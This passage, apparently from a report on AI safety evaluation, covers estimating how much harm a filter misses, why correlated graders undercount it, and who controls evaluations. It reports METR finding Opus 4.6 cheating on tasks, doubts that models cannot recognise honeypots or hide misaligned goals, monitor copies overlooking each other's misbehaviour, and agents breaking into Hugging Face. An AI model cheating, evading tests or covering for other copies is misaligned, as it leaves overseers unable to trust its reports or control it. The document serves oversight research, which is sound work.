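Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their conversations, which rules out human labelling of real traffic. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to predict a filter's mistakes without anyone reading the text. Their predictor, a separate model trained on labelled public data, receives the text and the filter's decision and estimates whether the decision is right.

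The Microsoft team tested how well predictors could identify wrong decisions by three open-weight filters across 13 public datasets. Each time, they left one dataset out of training to stand in for unfamiliar customer traffic. The filters missed between 46% and 59% of the texts they should have flagged. GPT-5.4, with instructions and 10 labelled examples, was the best predictor. It identified 62% to 67% of the wrong decisions by one filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, depending on the version of the instructions GPT-5.4 was given.

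GPT-5.4 gave only a verdict on each decision, but the team also trained smaller predictors that gave a probability of error. These probabilities were useful for ranking decisions but unreliable as estimates. Even for the best-calibrated pairing of filter and predictor, the predicted probability of a correct decision differed from the actual share of correct decisions by about 20 percentage points on average. An operator who added up these probabilities could report an error rate of 10% when the true rate was 30%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking decisions but not for estimating a filter's overall accuracy.

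A predictor is also another grader and has its own blind spots. Several predictors had some failures in common, and the public datasets may differ from what customers write. An evaluator could estimate a conditional miss rate under these rules by labeling conversations from volunteers or paid testers. The operator could also send the decisions ranked most doubtful back to the customer, whose staff are allowed to read them.

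### Estimating the total from two detectors

Biologists who can't count every fish in a lake use a method called capture and recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If the second batch includes 90% of the marked fish, they assume it includes 90% of all the fish. The same method can estimate how many harmful outputs exist when two detectors have examined the same outputs and people have removed the false alarms. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which discusses the method for factory inspection, lists the counts it requires: the defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both.

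If the filter catches $n_F$ harmful outputs, the grader catches $n_G$, and both catch $n_{FG}$, the estimated total is

$$\hat H = \frac{n_F\,n_G}{n_{FG}}$$

The grader must examine the outputs that the filter blocked as well as those it passed. With 1,000 harmful outputs and two detectors that catch 900 each, the estimate depends on how many they both catch:

| Overlap between the misses | Caught by both | Estimated total (true total 1,000) | Estimated filter misses (true number 100) |
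|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 810 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 855 | 947 | 47 |
| Identical | 900 | 900 | 0 |

The method assumes that the grader catches the same share of the harmful outputs that the filter missed as of those it blocked. In the second row, the grader caught 855 of the 900 harmful outputs that the filter blocked (95%), but only 45 of the 100 that got through (45%). The estimate is therefore too low whenever the grader and the filter tend to miss the same outputs.

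Published data on AI reviewers allow a check of the formula against a known total. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two language-model reviewers looked for 150 known errors. Together they found 85, including 35 that both found. Their individual counts therefore add up to 120, and the formula gives its highest estimate of the total, 103, if each found 60. It would predict at most 18 undiscovered errors, but there were 65.

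A low estimate can still show that a product has failed. If overlapping misses are the only problem, the true number of harmful outputs is at least as high as the estimate, so a product whose estimate exceeds its limit is over that limit. A product whose estimate is under the limit may still exceed it.

With three or more graders, an evaluator can use a latent class model, which treats whether each output is actually harmful as a hidden variable. Three graders can give eight patterns of verdicts, from "safe, safe, safe" to "harmful, harmful, harmful". The evaluator estimates the harmful rate and the graders' error rates that best explain how often each pattern occurs. With three graders, the model has seven unknowns (the harmful rate, three miss rates and three false-alarm rates) and the data provide seven independent frequencies, so none are left over to test the model's assumptions.

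The basic model assumes that the graders' errors are independent given whether an output is actually harmful. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests often violate this assumption because they work in similar ways, or because they all detect severe disease more easily than mild disease. Harmful outputs that every grader misses produce the pattern "safe, safe, safe", and the model counts most of them as safe.

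More elaborate latent class models allow for dependence between tests. But *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* says the common ones need constraints that vary with the number of tests and how the tests depend on one another. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't avoid the problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings. A latent class model that treated the ten as independent gave error rates that were too low.

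Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if models' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone can't narrow down the true rate of harmful outputs. Any rate from 0% to 100% could produce the same verdicts, because the graders might give the same patterns of verdicts to harmful and harmless outputs. Adding graders doesn't help, but outside evidence of how often a grader is right does, and blind human labels provide that evidence.

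### From zero flags to an upper limit

Suppose the grader flags none of 10,000 outputs that passed the filter. If $p$ is the true rate at which it flags such outputs, the chance of seeing no flags is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the flag rate is at most 0.03%. (Three divided by the number of outputs is a good approximation.)

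This is a limit on flags. If the conditional miss rate is $c$, the grader flags only a share $1-c$ of the harmful outputs, so the limit on harm is higher:

$$\text{true harmful rate} \le \frac{0.03\%}{1-c}$$

| Conditional miss rate | Upper limit on the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.033% |
| 55%, as in the running example | 0.067% |
| 63.5%, the one-sided 95% upper limit from 55 misses in 100 | 0.082% |
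| 84%, the minimum for the first-character prompts | 0.19% |
| 100%, a grader identical to the filter | No limit |

The limit of 0.082% combines two uncertain numbers, each with 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. To guarantee 95% overall, the evaluator can use a 97.5% limit for each number, which raises the combined limit to 0.105%. The evaluator can also use the formula to plan how many outputs to test. Showing that the harmful rate is below 0.01% takes about 67,000 outputs with none flagged if the grader misses 55% of harmful outputs, compared with 30,000 if the grader is perfect.

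The same reasoning works when the grader flags some outputs. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the true harmful rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by the lowest share of harmful outputs that the grader could be catching. This holds for any false-alarm rate, because false alarms only add flags. In the running example, the grader flagged 144 of 99,100 outputs, or 0.145%, and caught 45% of the harmful ones. Ignoring sampling error, the harmful rate is therefore at most 0.32%. If the evaluator also knows that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, the harmful rate must be at least 0.045%. The true rate, 0.10%, is between these bounds, and having people check the flags would narrow the range.

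These limits depend above all on how closely the test traffic resembles real use. An evaluator learns little about users who try to break the product from ten thousand ordinary questions, or about new attacks from known ones. The evaluator should calculate a separate limit for each kind of use and state which kinds the test left out. Even for ordinary use, a low rate can mean many harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that outputs too rare to show up in ordinary safety tests would still occur at the scale of a deployed product. A product that gives 10 million responses a day could produce 6,700 harmful ones without exceeding a limit of 0.067%.

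The outputs must also be independent. If a test sends 500 prompts 20 times each, and the prompt alone determines whether the response is harmful, the 10,000 outputs amount to only 500 independent cases. Zero flags would then put an upper bound of 0.6% on the flag rate, not 0.03%.

The evaluator must measure the conditional miss rate with the same filter, threshold and grader, and on harmful outputs similar to those in real traffic. Suppose the evaluator measured 55% on plainly worded harm, but the real traffic contains mostly disguised harm, of which the grader misses 90%. The limit is then 0.3%, not 0.067%. A better filter can also raise the conditional miss rate, because it removes the harmful outputs that are easiest to recognise. The evaluator must therefore remeasure this rate after every change to the filter, even if the grader stays the same.

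### What a second evaluation adds

Safety engineers often support one claim with two separate lines of evidence, such as testing a program and proving mathematically that it meets its specification. They call this a multi-legged argument, and they hope that if one leg rests on a false assumption, the other will still hold. In a 2007 mathematical study of such arguments, Bev Littlewood and David Wright gave a plausible example in which adding a second leg cut the doubt about a claim by two thirds.

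A second evaluation reduces doubt more when its assumptions differ more from those of the first. Suppose that each of two evaluations has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. If these chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both evaluations rest on false assumptions. Now suppose that each evaluation's total risk is still 10%, but both use the same prompts, which have a 5% chance of not resembling real use, and their other risks are independent. The chance that both rest on false assumptions is then about 5.3%, so the second evaluation roughly halves the doubt instead of dividing it by ten. If the evaluations share every assumption, the chance stays at 10%, however many outputs the second one adds.

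Littlewood and Wright also found that a second leg can lower confidence in the claim even when its evidence is entirely favourable. A safety evaluation can similarly lower confidence when its result is too clean. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should flag about 10 of 10,000 safe outputs. The chance that it flags none is about 0.005%, so zero flags suggests that the grader wasn't running, that the test code lost its verdicts, or that the false-alarm rate doesn't apply to these outputs.

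A second evaluation is therefore most useful when it doesn't rely on the first one's most doubtful assumption. If the first used a model grader on prompts that its own team wrote, running a different grader on the same outputs could reveal some of the first grader's misses, but it wouldn't resolve doubts about the prompts. Having people label a random sample of real conversations addresses both problems, although the sample may be too small to reveal rare harm. The first evaluation can cover many more outputs, so the two complement each other unless both follow a policy that permits the harm in question.

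## Who runs the evaluation and who controls its parts

An outside evaluator can label a random sample of real conversations only if the developer shares those conversations. Software engineers have long had standards for who checks a system, who pays for the check and who decides what the checkers may examine.

### Independence in software standards

Organisations that build safety-critical software often have a separate team check it, a process called independent verification and validation. The engineering association IEEE (2005) defined three parameters of this team's independence in its standard 1012-2004. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in developing the software, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the check, chooses what to test and how, and reports its findings without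 needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers don't control the budget for the check.

IEEE (2025) has since replaced that edition, but NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses the same three parameters. NASA funds its checking programme through a central directorate, although individual projects may also pay for services directly. The US National Academies found in a 1993 review of the Space Shuttle's software that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut checking when they should expand it.

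Managerial and financial independence together make up organisational independence. IEEE's definition of technical independence is too weak for a safety evaluation because it concerns where people and tools come from. A grader from another company would satisfy it but could still miss the same things as the filter. IEEE suggested that two independent sources were unlikely to produce similar errors, although in 1986 Knight and Leveson had already found many cases where separately written programs failed on the same input.

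The standard lets the checkers use one of the developers' tools if they first test that it contains no errors that could hide errors in the software. The equivalent for a grader is to measure its conditional miss rate. IEEE exempted off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, which makes sense for a compiler but would be a mistake for a popular guard model, which the product may also use as a filter.

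IEEE described five common arrangements and rated the independence of each:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | Separate staff who report to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
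| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, mainly checking that colleagues follow procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

According to IEEE, regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement for software whose failure could kill people. The "embedded evaluators" that AI companies promised in 2026 come from outside those companies, so they are closer to IEEE's integrated form than to its embedded form.

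### An outsider with the developer's grader

Suppose a company sells an agent that handles email, and attackers try to trick it into sending passwords to strangers. In a test, the company's filter lets 99,100 actions through, and 100 of them leak a password. The company hires an outside laboratory, pays it in advance and lets it publish whatever it finds. But the laboratory grades the actions with the company's own grader, which is the same classifier as the filter, so it finds no leaks.

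The company's security team runs the same test with a dummy mailbox and counts the passwords that arrive. It correctly finds all 100, although its members work for a manager who wants to launch the product. The team has technical independence, while the laboratory, whose result is wrong, has organisational independence.

Using its own grader might not help the laboratory if the company chose which actions the grader could read. If the company picked 1,000 of the actions and none of them leaked a password, even a perfect grader would find no leaks.

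The security team's manager can keep its result secret, so the company could publish the laboratory's count of zero leaks without mentioning the 100 that the team found. The team may also share the filter builders' assumptions. If everyone at the company expects passwords to leak by email, the team may not think to check whether the agent also posts them on a website.

### What the evaluator has to control or inspect

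An outside evaluator needs to control the prompts, the grader and the choice of outputs to label. The evaluator usually only needs to inspect the developer's filter settings and version records.

| Item | What the evaluator needs | Cost of going without |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | To write or choose them, and compare them with the filter's training data | The filter may do well only because it trained on similar prompts |
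| Grader | To bring one, or to know the lineage and policy of the developer's | A copy of the filter finds none of the harmful outputs that got past it |
| Outputs that passed | To draw a random sample, including outputs the grader labelled safe | No estimate of the conditional miss rate, and so no upper limit on harm |
| Filter settings | To see the thresholds in the test and in the product | The test may have used a stricter filter than users meet |
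| Version records | To see the exact versions of the model, filters and test code, with dates | Nobody can tell which product the result describes |
| Publication | To publish unfavourable results, with redactions only for stated reasons | Readers may see only the favourable results |

Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful outputs at the product's threshold and 5% at a stricter one. Of 1,000 harmful outputs, 100 would reach users of the product, but the filter would let only 50 through in a test at the stricter threshold. Even a perfect grader would count only half of the harmful outputs that reach users. The version records should include changes to the test code, since a model may have helped write it, as Opus 4.6 did.

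The harm from losing control over publication is less obvious. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a product has a serious flaw, and that an evaluator would find such a flaw 80% of the time and never report one that isn't there. One clean report lowers the chance to 17%. Now suppose the developer secretly hires three such evaluators, whose errors are independent, and publishes a single clean report if it gets one. If the product is flawed, at least one evaluator will miss it 49% of the time ($1 - 0.8^3$). The chance of a flaw after the clean report is therefore 33%, about twice what the reader believes.

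A cheap protection is to let evaluators announce that they have started, so that people can ask about a report that never appears.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, had this protection when it reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's report estimates the risk that the model's autonomous actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 3 March version, and an earlier review covers the 11 February version.

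Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of its own internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from the team, partly through a joint Slack channel. METR added its own measurements of the model's abilities. It agreed that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought some information in one of them could be public.

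Anthropic could veto the review, but it allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way. METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's, and says the change didn't affect its major conclusions. Under IEEE's definition, a veto breaches managerial independence even if nobody uses it. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

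METR rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning and analysis | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe that Opus 4.6's misaligned actions substantially enable is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Agree |
| Anthropic's standard training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Agree |
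| Anthropic's alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |

In its first review, METR mostly agreed with the claim about training but objected that Anthropic had considered reinforcement learning as the main source of misaligned goals. METR thought that earlier stages of training could also produce them. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped this objection, another significant one and six minor ones.

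METR's main remaining doubt was whether Anthropic's tests could detect misaligned goals at all. The tests relied on artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave, and METR expected that models could recognise these as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though its infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating differed between the two. METR said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

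The second major objection concerned how Anthropic ruled out dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. At first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR couldn't tell how much pressure this had put on them, and recommended tests that would set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

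METR also learned privately that Anthropic's test of covert side tasks had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at completing such tasks unnoticed than its system card suggests. These findings made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Some of the evidence also came from tests graded mostly by a related model. In several honeypots, Opus 4.6 acted as a monitor, and Anthropic checked whether it would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the grading and may share Opus 4.6's blind spots.

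METR objected in writing that the model might recognise these honeypots, but not that a related model had graded them. It recommended using several different models and human checks for other important reviews, such as scanning training tasks for incentives to seek power. It also suggested setting aside some alignment tests that Anthropic would never use to improve a model, and pointed out that a prompt that triggers misbehaviour in one copy of Claude might also work on the copies that monitor it.

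METR doesn't list the raw outputs of Anthropic's tests among the evidence it received. Without them, it couldn't have labelled a sample of the outputs that Opus 4.5 had passed. Its reviews are good evidence about the strength of Anthropic's argument, but they don't provide a miss rate for Anthropic's grader.

### What the pledges and rules require

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This access would let evaluators inspect nearly everything in the table of requirements, but it wouldn't require them to use a grader that differs from the filter or to label outputs that both the grader and the filter had passed.

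OpenAI and five other technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessments of its safety controls. That wording would allow an outside firm to use OpenAI's own grader, so the commitment requires only organisational independence.

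The same question applies to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Illinois's SB 315, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. A rule that defines independence by ownership, fees and conflicts of interest requires only organisational independence. To require technical independence, it would also have to cover the evaluation's components, for example by making the evaluator disclose the grader's lineage or measure the grader's conditional miss rate on the filtered product. Anyone relying on an evaluation under one of these rules should check whether the rule has such a clause and is in force.

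OpenAI has gone furthest in publishing the terms of its programme. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. Depending on the task, these assessors can get saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. ITPro describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Task |
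|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it discovers |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

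Transluce's task comes closest to checking technical independence, because a grader that shares a blind spot with the tested model or its monitor leaves a gap in the evaluation. Apollo's access includes selected models, training data, behaviour that OpenAI's systems have flagged, and records of interventions. To measure what the safeguards missed, Apollo would also have to run the models itself or get a random sample of unflagged behaviour.

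### Disputes over access

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and noted that the programme was voluntary, but argued that it didn't provide the employee-level access Altman had promised.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In her view, employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

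OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can use a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally.

Conversations with employees were already sensitive. Around the start of October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed the Journal's account that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

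Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired had helped to investigate the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

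KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, gives the other two accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking openly.

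OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

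OpenAI hasn't given details of the breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it hasn't, and in November it chose METR as one of four assessors.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make evaluations less informative. An employee may know of an overlap that no document mentions, such as the same model having labelled the training data for both the filter and the grader. Employees unsure what they may say will probably answer only the questions that evaluators ask. Written rules on what employees can share would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who talk to evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for the November programme include a section on discussions with employees.

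### The case for limits on access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators can do. Unreleased models, training data and source code are valuable to competitors and could be dangerous in attackers' hands, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. If a report describes what a filter misses before the developer has fixed it, attackers can use the report to get past the filter. An evaluator might also later work for a competitor. OpenAI's protocols therefore cover a secure on-site environment, a delay before publishing some findings, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

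Very close access can also weaken technical independence. Evaluators who work beside developers for months may adopt the developers' assumptions about which attacks matter and which grader to trust. For this reason, IEEE rated the integrated arrangement as only conditionally independent. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having some of its staff choose the prompts and grader before they talk to the developer's team.

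These arguments justify restricting what evaluators publish or take out of the building more than restricting what they see. METR's reviews show that evaluators can see material without publishing it. METR read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and reported that they had little influence on its conclusions. The public couldn't have known this if METR hadn't read them.

Confidentiality is an even weaker reason for letting the developer choose which outputs an evaluator labels. If the outputs come from test prompts rather than real users, and the evaluator reads them on the developer's premises, a random sample of 1,000 usually exposes little more confidential information than a sample of the same size picked by the developer.
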